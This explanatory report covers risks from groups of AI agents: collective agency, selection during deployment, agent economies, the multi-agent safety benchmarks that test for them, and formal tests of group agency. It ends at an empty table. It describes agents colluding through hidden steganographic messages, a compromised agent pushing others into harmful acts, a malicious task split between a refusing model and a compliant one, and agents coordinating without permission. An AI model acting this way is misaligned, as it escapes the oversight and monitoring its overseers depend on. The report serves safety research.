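# Multi-agent AI risks that no current evaluation covers: collective agency, slow selection and large agent economies

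## What does it mean for a risk to arise from a group of AI agents?

A multi-agent risk is a risk of harm from the way several AI systems interact. It can arise even when no individual system is faulty. The subject has grown as AI agents have spread, because an organisation's agents soon deal with the agents of its customers and suppliers, and with those of strangers.

An agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with tools and memory, that takes actions towards a task over several steps. A program that takes a question, searches the web, fills in a booking form and checks the confirmation is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers the question is not. Definitions differ in some details. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) requires that a human has specified the agent's goals. *What Do We Need for an Agentic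 Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) uses a thirty-year-old list of four properties: autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability, which means the capacity to deal with other agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. A setting's population is all the agents in it, along with their models, prompts and owners.

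*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose half the town's diners have such assistants, and each restaurant runs its own booking agent, which responds to the cancellations by overbooking or demanding deposits. These agents have different principals, and nobody planned how they would interact. Each does what its owner asked, but booking dinner becomes harder for everyone.

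### How every agent can pass and the group still fail

An evaluation is any planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Most safety testing still examines one system at a time, but some benchmarks involve several agents. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, copies of a language model share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and the score depends on whether the resource survives. Hammond and colleagues report that even with the best of the 15 models in that study, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

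A small driving experiment in the same work shows what such testing can miss. The experimenters trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. A separate model described a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance coming up from behind, and each driving model chose a simple move such as changing lanes. The two trained models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies of GPT-3.5.

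We can reasonably infer that each model would pass its own country's driving test, but Hammond and colleagues give no scores for either model on roads where everyone follows that country's rule. They concede that a choice among a few simple moves may tell us little about real vehicles with complex sensors. But the logic does not depend on realism, because the two models failed together as a result of each being trained for its own country's roads.

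*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes the same point formally. It starts with a set of dangerous programs and defines a system as safe if none of its agents ever requests one of them. An agent is safe in isolation if a system consisting of that agent alone is safe on every input. A property is *compositional* if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. The paper constructs two agents that are each safe in isolation but form an unsafe system when they can send each other messages, so safety in this sense is not compositional. The counterexample doesn't show how often real groups fail in this way.

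The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states the idea most neatly: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Variants now appear across the literature, including in the Australian government's publication, though the government commissioned that study from the same institute. This repetition adds little evidence about how common or serious such failures are.

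### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. Much later work borrows the report's taxonomy, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, now includes all of it as its entry on multi-agent risks. The taxonomy leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way from a single system. It sorts the remaining failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

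*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, as with the two cars and the ambulance. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It covers any outcome in which at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse, such as a lake emptied by overfishing or a war. *Collusion* is cooperation where people wanted competition, for example when pricing programs settle on high prices at customers' expense.

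Progress in AI should affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents may act on those incentives more effectively.

The seven risk factors are mechanisms that can cause such failures, largely regardless of the agents' goals. The examples below all come from the same report, and some are from outside AI.

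| Risk factor | What it means | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another does not, and may gain by hiding it | A buyer who cannot trust the seller walks away from a sound used car |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links alters the behaviour of the whole network | One model update connects or disconnects a vast number of agents that depend on it |
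| Selection pressures | Training, and later choices by developers and users, favour some behaviours over others | Ranking agents against their rivals favours aggression or deceit |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | Two pricing bots on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make threats that nobody is able to call off | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system, meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated |
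| Emergent agency | New capabilities or goals appear at the level of the group | A termite colony builds a mound |
| Multi-agent security | Connections among agents open new ways to attack and new things to attack | One doctored image spreads harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

The factors overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete. A dispute might begin because one side has private information, escalate because both sides keep reacting to each other, and drag on because neither can make a promise that the other believes. The scheme is also untidy because its three failure modes depend on what the agents are trying to achieve, so harm from incompetence or a security hole fits none of them and is covered only by the risk factors.

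### Emergence and accumulation

Writers on groups of agents use the word "emergent" loosely. Strictly, a property is emergent when a group has it but no member has it in isolation. In accumulation, by contrast, each member contributes a little of something and the total is large.

Another of the report's experiments is a case of accumulation. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles. GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions correctly from the original articles, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each rewrite is enough to produce this drop, so a tester who carefully measured one rewrite could have roughly predicted the result of eight. A tester can't predict an emergent property this way, because a single agent shows nothing to measure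 and multiply.

Some cases are hard to place in either category. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that an adversary can split a malicious task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. On one task, generating vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Hammond and colleagues list this case under emergent agency in their overview, but they also cite it in the sentence that separates emergence from "mere accumulations", without making clear which of the two it illustrates. Accumulation seems the better description, because a human combines the skill of one model with the compliance of the other. Under either description, testing each model alone would have missed the danger.

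Emergent properties also divide into capabilities and goals. The report illustrates both with a termite mound. A single termite may be unable to build one, but the colony does so proficiently, so the *capability* belongs to the colony. For goals, Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ascribe a goal to something only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. It would be unreasonable to describe a single termite as having the goal of building a mound, but the same description predicts the colony's behaviour very well, so in that sense the *goal* belongs to the colony too.

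A group of agents can gain a new capability without a new goal, or a new goal without a striking new capability. A set of narrow tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound. This would be a new capability even if nothing in the system's behaviour pointed towards such a compound. The report's example of a new goal is a group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot has a simple job, such as raising user engagement or filtering out content that users dislike, but together they subtly shift users' political views in a consistent direction. The goal is emergent if we can predict what the bots will do next better by assuming that the group is moving opinion in that direction than by looking at each bot's job description. Making "better" precise requires a formal definition of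 collective agency.

The moderation bots are hypothetical. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and their section on it was the only one on a risk factor to lack a case study. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary from the same month, said that most of the dynamics in the taxonomy had not yet appeared. By August 2026 Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, thought the earlier warnings had come true. His *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* pointed to several incidents in which groups of agents had coordinated, some of them without permission. He allowed for two explanations of the most prominent incident, only the second of which would be collective agency: contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may be better understood as an agent in its own right.

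### Level, time span and size

Three kinds of group risk are especially hard to catch with tests of single agents, or with short tests of a few agents, because each involves a change in something the test holds fixed.

A group of AI agents has collective agency when treating it as one agent with a goal predicts its joint behaviour well. A risk of this kind arises from the group because the behaviour has to be described at the group level. If a group of moderation bots has collective agency, for example, an inspector who reads each bot's log separately will find only ordinary post filtering, and has to look at what the bots are doing as a group to see the pattern.

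Selection during deployment happens over a longer time span. A population changes because people, or automatic processes, keep and copy some variants more often than others. No individual agent has to change for this to happen. Hammond and colleagues compare training a single model to the growth of one organism. In their comparison, natural selection corresponds to the later choices of developers, customers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban. Suppose a company runs a hundred sales agents with slightly different prompts, and each month replaces the ten that sold least with copies of the ten that sold most. If pushier agents sell more, the group will be pushier after a year, even though every prompt in use was there on the first day and may have passed a test then. Without the monthly replacement, the mix would stay the same however long the agents competed for customers.

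In a large mixed economy, the number and variety of agents change. An agent economy is a setting in which many agents with different owners trade, bargain or compete for resources. It doesn't match any single entry in the taxonomy, because network effects and feedback loops both matter in it and any of the three failure modes can result. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers by who controls them. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet in the open with no authority over them all. The restaurant bookings belong to the third tier, but a laboratory test with a few copies of one model resembles the first, where somebody can inspect and stop everything.

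The number of agents matters because a population's behaviour can change in kind as it grows. In mathematical models of simple learning agents, chaos (motion so sensitive to its starting point that nobody can forecast it) can become the norm as agents are added, although Hammond and colleagues knew of no sign of it in frontier AI systems. Variety is harder to reason about, because a population can be dangerous when its agents are too different or too similar. The two driving models blocked the ambulance because they differed. But if most agents in an economy run on a handful of similar models, they share blind spots and may all fail at once.

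## What do present safety tests of multiple agents cover?

By late 2026, researchers had dozens of safety evaluations for groups of AI agents. Most of these tests give a fixed group of agents a predefined task and check for a harm that the tester chose beforehand, such as a leaked secret or a rigged price. These tests are unlikely to catch a goal nobody anticipated, a change in the mix of agents in a population, or a breakdown that only a large and varied economy can produce.

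### Nine benchmarks out of forty

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic count, cataloguing 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. To qualify, a benchmark had to involve agents that use tools, run code or otherwise act on an environment, measure safety explicitly, and give enough detail for others to repeat it. One author read every paper and labelled each of ten risk categories as a primary focus, a secondary focus or absent. Three language models then checked the labels for mistakes and suggested no change to 99.1% of them. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates the coding's reliability, because the models were reviewing a human's existing answers and no second person coded the papers independently.

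Nine of the 40 benchmarks have multi-agent risk as a primary focus, more than for any other category. Only two of the nine had passed peer review. The table gives the harm each one tests and one result, as Li and colleagues summarise them. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested, so the results are a better guide to the tests than to today's agents.

| Benchmark | Harm tested | One reported result |
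|---|---|---|
| PsySafe | Dangerous behaviour spreads from agents given "dark" personality traits | Under one attack, the measure of dangerous conduct reached 98–100%, even on harmless tasks |
| AgentLeak | Private data leaks through messages, shared memory or tool use | Checking only the final output missed 41.7% of violations |
| MultiAgentFraudBench | Agents collude in financial fraud on a social platform | Collusion roughly doubled the rate of fraud across the population, to 41.0% |
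| ColludeBench | Agents collude through hidden messages | The audit caught every colluding run, with no false alarms |
| Colosseum | Some agents in a cooperative task secretly favour their own coalition | Hidden collusion raised the coalition's advantage by 18.5% |
| MAGPIE | Agents that must work together give away secrets | Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of sensitive information despite instructions not to |
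| BAD-ACTS | A compromised agent pushes the others into harmful acts | Attacks succeeded in 3% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and set-up |
| SafeAgents | The design of a team makes it easier to attack | On one set of tasks, attack success rose from 62.5% for a single agent to 83.7% for a centrally managed team |
| TAMAS | Six kinds of attack, including impersonation and colluding agents | Every configuration was highly vulnerable |

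All nine benchmarks run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and give the agents a limited set of tools. Six measure only safety, so a group of agents that refused every request could score very well. Li and colleagues conclude that the category is narrower than a count of nine suggests. They add that no benchmark yet tests production deployments for cascading failures between agents or for long-run emergent coordination. In a cascading failure, one agent's error spreads through the others and does more harm than the first agent could have done alone.

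If that statement means only that nobody has benchmarked these failures in live systems, it follows almost directly from the fact that all nine benchmarks use sandboxes. But it is no longer true if it means that nobody has benchmarked cascades at all.

The catalogue also omits GovSim, the test in which copies of a model share a fishing lake, even though the lake's survival depends on the group. Nine is therefore a minimum even for the period that Li and colleagues searched.

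### What a pass means in two of the nine

In ColludeBench, agents work in a market with two sellers, an auction, a peer-review process, or a set of software connectors. The agents may hide messages to one another inside ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography. An auditing procedure checks the record of each run for collusion. Its score consists of the share of colluding runs it catches and the share of honest runs it wrongly flags. The procedure made no mistakes of either kind in 600 runs. In the simulation, collusion reduced consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay, from 79.3 to zero.

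A pass in ColludeBench is therefore evidence that the audit can recognise the kinds of collusion in the benchmark, but very little evidence about whether a particular model would collude if left alone. Still, ColludeBench could reveal a simple case of collective agency. If two sellers secretly set prices together, we can predict their prices well by treating them as one firm with one goal. The benchmark couldn't reveal selection, because its score doesn't depend on which sellers stay in the market and get copied. Its two-seller market is also very different from a large mixed economy.

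BAD-ACTS tests teams in which one compromised agent tries to manipulate the others into a harmful action. The core dataset has 188 examples of such actions in 17 categories, and the tests covered five agent systems and eight language models. Each episode is an attack aimed at one listed action, and fixed rules determine whether the attack succeeded. The success rate ranged from 3% for Qwen3 in a debate arrangement to 53% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but larger models were often more vulnerable than smaller ones. Warning the agents about possible adversaries helped only slightly.

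In BAD-ACTS, a team passes an episode if it doesn't carry out the harmful action, whether it resisted or was too incompetent to do what the attacker wanted. BAD-ACTS could not reveal any of the three risks. The tester puts the harmful goal in a single agent, so nobody needs to look for a goal at the level of the group. The score also doesn't depend on any change in the population, and the agents work as a team rather than compete in a market.

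MultiAgentFraudBench comes closer to an economy-wide test than either of these, because one of its scores is the rate of fraud across a whole simulated population. But it covers only fraud, of 28 types, so it would not detect the many other ways a market could fail.

Even a single agent can pass a safety benchmark and still behave unsafely in the same environment. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distilled each of three safety benchmarks into a short list of rules that stopped the failures in that benchmark. Agents given these rules still behaved unsafely in more than 20% of newly generated situations that used the same tools. These situations were designed to expose failures, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

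### Whether the group causes the failure

A failure in a group of agents isn't necessarily caused by the group. An agent that obeys malicious instructions on a web page when it works alone will probably obey them in a team too, and a test of the team will record a success for the attacker. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks how often evaluations deal with this problem by auditing 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of a multi-agent system. Some of the nine benchmarks, including MAGPIE and SafeAgents, are also among the 44, so the two counts can't be added.

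The natural remedy is to run the same attack on a single agent and compare the results. This comparison made sense for 21 of the 44 works, but only six included it. SafeAgents is one of the six, and its jump from 62.5% to 83.7% is more informative than most figures in this field because it gives an estimate of how much the team structure added. A single agent can't serve as a comparison for harms such as collusion, which require more than one agent. For these harms, a tester can keep the group and change the relation between its members, for example by cutting a communication channel. Yang and colleagues considered this kind of comparison appropriate for 36 works, 12 of which included one.

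Only 18 of the 44 works in the audit gave an exact number of agents, so readers often can't tell how large the tested groups were. Thirteen works calculated an "attack success rate", but they counted different events under that name, so their rates may not be comparable.

Of the 44 works, 42 keep the group's membership fixed, so selection can't happen in them, whatever the tester measures. The other two let agents create new agents during a run, to a limited extent and under one administrator, but that is not enough by itself to produce selection.

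### Newer tests of cascades, shared limits and long runs

Li and colleagues stopped searching in March 2026, and their count of nine is now out of date. *CoSec* (2026) is a benchmark for the security of agents in communities, and it cites AgentSocialBench, a 2026 benchmark of privacy risks in social networks of agents. *ORBIT* (2026) is a framework for building multi-agent safety and security evaluations. The audit of 44 works includes ACIARena, a benchmark for malicious instructions that cascade from one agent to the next. Any new figure depends on whether one counts benchmarks, frameworks or every paper that contains a security evaluation.

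Several of the new tests address cascades directly. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), experimenters insert false claims early in chains of two or three agents and track whether later agents correct, preserve, weaken or amplify them. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, built a larger benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 1,500 questions in ten subject areas and datasets. They tested six ways of organising agents, including a simple sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy.

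Their method is to run each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and to compare what goes into and comes out of every agent. They score four kinds of discrepancy, such as factual errors and irrelevance, from 0 to 1. For each agent $v$ they then fit two matrices:

$$x_v^{\text{in}} \approx A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} \approx M_v x_v^{\text{in}}$$

Here $f_v$ lists the discrepancies that reach the agent from the planted error and from other agents. The matrix $A_v$ describes how these combine in the agent's input, and $M_v$ describes how much of each discrepancy the agent passes on. Chaining the matrices in the order the agents run gives a prediction for the final answer. Suppose two agents work in sequence and there is one kind of error. If the first agent passes on 0.8 of the error and the second passes on 0.5 of what it receives, then 0.4 of the original error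 reaches the answer.

Yu and colleagues used the method to predict how strongly different set-ups would respond to planted errors. The rank correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. This suggests that the cascades they studied are closer to accumulation than to emergence, because measurements of the individual agents predict much of the result. However, the researchers took those measurements while the agents were working together, so a tester who had only examined each agent in isolation would not have them. The benchmark fills part of the gap that Li and colleagues identified, but it consists of questions with known answers, and a wrong answer to one of these is very different from an outage that spreads through several companies' systems.

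*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) is a new toolkit from researchers at Microsoft and two universities for finding failures that arise when agents divide up work inside a company. It lists 13 such risks and turns some of them into five small simulated workflows. In one, five customer-service agents separately handle support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation, and a finance agent reviews large requests. A single customer contacts the service agents one after another. Each can pay compensation up to its own limit, but the company also caps the total that one customer may receive. The agents can look up the policy and the customer's past payments, and the experimenters can vary the performance pressure on the agents.

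An episode is one such series of contacts. It passes if the payment ledger shows that total compensation stayed within the cap, so it can fail even when every payment was within the limit of the agent that made it. Ma and colleagues record separately whether the agents completed the customer's task, because the service can look successful while the company overpays. They also require evidence from the record that the interaction contributed to the violation, which addresses the complaint about failures that happen in a group but don't result from the interaction.

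This is a clear example of agents that each follow their own rules but together break a shared one. The harm again comes from accumulation, here of small payments. Agents pass by obeying a rule written in advance, so the workflow could not reveal a goal that no one had thought to check for. It also cannot test for selection or economy-wide failures, because its roles are fixed and belong to one company. Ma and colleagues found that interaction failures recurred across the workflows they ran.

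The nearest thing to a long-run test is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which language-model agents run competing vending businesses. Li and Acquisti (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails that the agents sent one another in 20 runs, each covering a simulated year. The runs included 13 leading models. The main classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. Such emails appeared in every run, although nobody had designed the runs to provoke them. They were associated with scarcity and the other party's behaviour, and a model's rank did not predict how many it sent.

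A simulated year gives problems time to develop, and the agents act for separate principals, as they would in a real agent economy. But Li and Acquisti score individual emails, and a market could drift towards high prices or a particular kind of seller without changing the share of emails that the classifier flags.

### The agent-system evaluation gap

In their August 2026 framework, commissioned by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Gradient Institute researchers use the term "agent-system evaluation gap" for cases where every agent passes its own evaluation but the system still fails in deployment. They think these failures often need time to appear, spread and grow, so question-and-answer tests generally can't find them.

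The framework recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. Testers should start with few agents and few permitted actions, and add more as their confidence grows. They should also introduce faults deliberately, for example by making an agent unavailable, corrupting an intermediate result or delaying a reply, and measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

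This advice assumes that somebody can assemble all the agents. The easiest of the framework's three tiers covers systems that a single organisation governs. Even there, according to the framework, existing benchmarks rely on simplified simulations that leave a wide gap between what testers evaluate and what happens in deployment. A company whose agent deals with strangers' agents on the open internet can't put the whole system in a sandbox, because it controls only its own part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls for methods and tools designed for the whole ecosystem, and says that no single party can carry out the necessary interventions.

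In the same framework, the Gradient Institute's researchers report that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, greatly expanded its coverage of agents and found that interactions between them add further risks. This finding isn't evidence of how well any particular test can measure those risks.

Present safety tests cover slow change least. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that systematically measures how safety degrades over extended interaction, and none whose results anyone had checked against data on real incidents. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that capability tests also rarely examine whether a system of agents makes lasting improvements over repeated runs. Li and colleagues propose that future safety tests follow each agent for at least ten sessions. That would help to catch an agent whose memory fills with outdated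 instructions or whose behaviour drifts. It would not catch selection, because owners could replace cautious agents with copies of pushy ones without any agent's behaviour changing between its first session and its tenth.

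## When does a group of agents count as an agent itself?

To test whether a group of AI agents has a goal of its own, a tester must first decide what would count as having one. Philosophers debated this question about committees, firms and string quartets long before anyone connected language models to each other. Some set strict conditions, such as an intention that the members share or a procedure by which the group forms its own judgments. Others look only at behaviour and count a group as an agent if treating it as one predicts what it will do. The choice matters for safety because the strict conditions exclude some of the groups that worry researchers.

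### Shared intentions and group judgments

*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) uses an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to show that acting together takes more than strategic interaction, in which each person acts on expectations about what the others will do. Two strangers who walk side by side along a crowded pavement keep adjusting to each other to avoid colliding, but they are not taking a walk together.

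Bratman gives five conditions that are together sufficient for a shared intention. Suppose two people mean to travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both go. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the boot of a car. Each also intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to each other along the way. Each will keep the intention only as long as the other does. All of this is more or less common knowledge between them. The travellers can have different reasons for going. Bratman doesn't claim that the conditions are necessary, so some other mental structure might also be sufficient.

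Other philosophers think that acting together requires more than individual planning. Bratman contrasts his view with John Searle's, which relies on a special "we-intention" in each person's mind, and with Gilbert's, which relies on a joint commitment that brings mutual obligations.

AI agents that write a common plan in a shared file, check one another's progress and adjust might come close to meeting Bratman's conditions, if language models have intentions at all. The hypothetical moderation bots that together shift users' political views would not, because no bot has a plan that involves the others. A safety test based on shared intention would therefore not flag them.

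Another demanding approach is based on how a group makes decisions. Suppose three AI agents review loan applications and can approve a loan only if the applicant has sufficient income and genuine documents.

| Agent | Is the income sufficient? | Are the documents genuine? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

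The majority view is inconsistent even though each agent's views are consistent. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma. He argues that any group that avows purposes will face it, and must resolve it by requiring the group as a whole, rather than each member, to reason consistently. The three agents could do this by voting only on income and documents, then applying the rule to the results. They would then approve a loan that two of the three would refuse, and in that sense the approval is the group's own judgment.

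In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit call a group an agent when it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. The members need not share the group's beliefs or aims. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, including the members' acquiescence and a capacity for commitment.

Strategic voting is a problem for this account. If agent B wants to stop the loan, it can vote that the income is too low, although it believes otherwise. The group then refuses the loan and records a judgment about income that two of its three members think is false. B's motive easily explains this, but it makes little sense as the reasoning of a single mind. *Accounting for groups* uses evidence from a powerful international regulatory board to argue similarly that the board's way of reaching judgments can violate each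 of List and Pettit's conditions, and that the behaviour of individual members readily explains why.

### Predicting behaviour instead

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the behavioural answer. It describes the "intentional stance", a strategy for predicting what something will do. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. We could sometimes predict the same behaviour from physics, or from knowing what a device is built to do, as we do with an alarm clock. But for people, most animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical method. Dennett claims that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

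Dennett thinks anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact, so agency isn't a matter of taste. In his example, Martians can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order by telephone. If they see only the movements, they miss that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

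The same reasoning applies to groups. If we could swap some members or reorder their messages and the group still reached the same result, then the pattern is in the group, and we would miss it by following each member. However, Dennett gives no procedure for checking this. Hammond and colleagues adopted his view in 2025 and suggested a mathematical tool called a causal game as a natural next step. Hammond then contributed to work that used causal games for this purpose.

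### A formal test, one piece at a time

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns the behavioural view into definitions. It begins with a *causal game*, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that represent decisions, chance events or payoffs. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

Every variable in the diagram also has a *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule that produces it. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy, meaning what it would do for each thing it might observe. The mechanism of a payoff is the rule that turns outcomes into payoffs. For example, the speed a driver chooses is an ordinary variable, while the scale of fines is a mechanism. If the authorities double the fines and the driver slows down, the driver's policy has responded to a change in the payoff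 rule.

These extra variables are necessary because an agent's goal shows up in what it would have done if things had been different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already defined an agent in a similar way, roughly as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

The next piece is a *utility function* $U$, which gives every outcome a number. Let $c$ stand for the setting of all the other mechanisms. A policy $\pi$ is a *best response* if no other policy would give a higher expected utility in that context:

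$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U \mid \pi', c\,\right]$$

A decision counts as an agent with utility $U$ if its policy is a best response in every context, including contexts that never occur. When several agents respond to one another, a solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that are all best responses at once. A game can have more than one. Jørgensen and colleagues allow other notions of rationality but use best response for most of their results.

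The definition so far would count everything as an agent, because a utility function that rates all outcomes equally makes every policy a best response. Dennett illustrates the problem with the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. He replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the agent to be *non-trivial*, meaning that it responds differently to the same observations in at least two contexts. The lectern does not qualify because it does the same thing in every context.

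The last piece is causal abstraction. Take a detailed model that contains every member of the group, and a simple model in which a single decision stands for all of them. A translation $\tau$ turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and a translation $\omega$ does the same for changes to the mechanisms. The simple model is a valid abstraction if

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V);\, y\big) \;=\; P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^{*};\, \omega(y)\big)$$

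for every change $y$ that $\omega$ covers, including no change at all. Here $V$ and $V^{*}$ are the outcomes in the two models. In words, we can change the group and then summarise what happened, or summarise the change and ask the simple model what will happen, and both routes must lead to the same answer. If there are several solutions, the two models must agree on the whole set. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change in the simple model also corresponds to some change in the detailed one. A group counts as a collective agent when such a model exists and its single decision is a non-trivial agent.

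A group can share a goal and still fail this test. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each receive 1 if both choose option 0, 2 if both choose option 1, and nothing if they choose differently. If both choose option 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always take option 1, so the simple model predicts the pair's behavior incorrectly. If each agent instead assumed that the other would respond with its best reply, both would choose option 1 and the pair would pass. Whether two agents form a collective agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

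### Actor and critic

Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, while the critic's utility depends only on how accurate its prediction is. Neither part maximises reward, because the actor gets full utility from a high prediction even if the prediction is wrong, and the critic scores as well for correctly predicting a low reward as a high one.

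Suppose a robot can press one of two buttons. Button A sends it to the right-hand room 20% of the time and otherwise to the left-hand room, while button B sends it to the right-hand room 70% of the time. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in the right-hand room and 0.1 in the left-hand room. An accurate critic predicts

$$A:\; 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26, \qquad B:\; 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.66,$$

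so the actor presses B. Now swap the rewards between the rooms. The critic's predictions become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that simply maximised reward would also have pressed B before the swap and A after it.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every combination of probabilities in their one-step version of the system, so the simple model with one reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the pair. This resolves a puzzle about incentives. The whole system clearly has an incentive to influence which room the robot ends up in, but a standard method that reads incentives off the arrows of a causal diagram suggests that neither part does. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the one-agent model as an alternative but gave no argument for it.

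The proof doesn't cover changes to the critic, because the simple model doesn't include one. If someone forced the critic to always rate button A at 1, the actor would press A even when B gave far more reward. The pair behaves like a reward-maximiser only while the critic can correct its predictions.

### Countries as agents

For a group whose members vote, Jørgensen and colleagues built a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country chooses a level of pollution $q_c$, and $Q$ is the world total. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total. The researchers then tried to replace all the citizens of each country with one agent whose utility has the same shape:

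$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q_c$ to zero gives $A_c - 2B_c q_c - 2D_c Q = 0$. Solving for $q_c$ and adding up over the countries yields the equilibrium:

$$Q = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c A_c/B_c}{1 + \sum_c D_c/B_c}, \qquad q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q$$

Take two countries with $A = 12$, $B = 1$ and $D = 0.5$ each. The world total is $Q = 12/2 = 6$, and each country pollutes $6 - 0.5 \times 6 = 3$. Suppose a campaign in the first country lowers its $A$ to 8. The total falls to $Q = 10/2 = 5$. The first country pollutes $4 - 2.5 = 1.5$ and the second pollutes $6 - 2.5 = 3.5$. The second country's preferences haven't changed, but it pollutes 0.5 more because the world total has fallen, which cancels a third of the first country's cut of 1.5. Anyone who treated the second country's pollution as fixed would miss this increase.

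In the simulation, the experimenters changed individual citizens' preferences, much as a tax or an advocacy campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 of these changes to translate them into changes in the countries' utilities, then tested it on 500 new ones. They compared the result with a baseline that always predicts the original pollution levels, and did this for three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make it worthwhile to report honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' votes. Under random dictator, the country follows the preferences of one randomly chosen citizen.

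| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error with one agent per country | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
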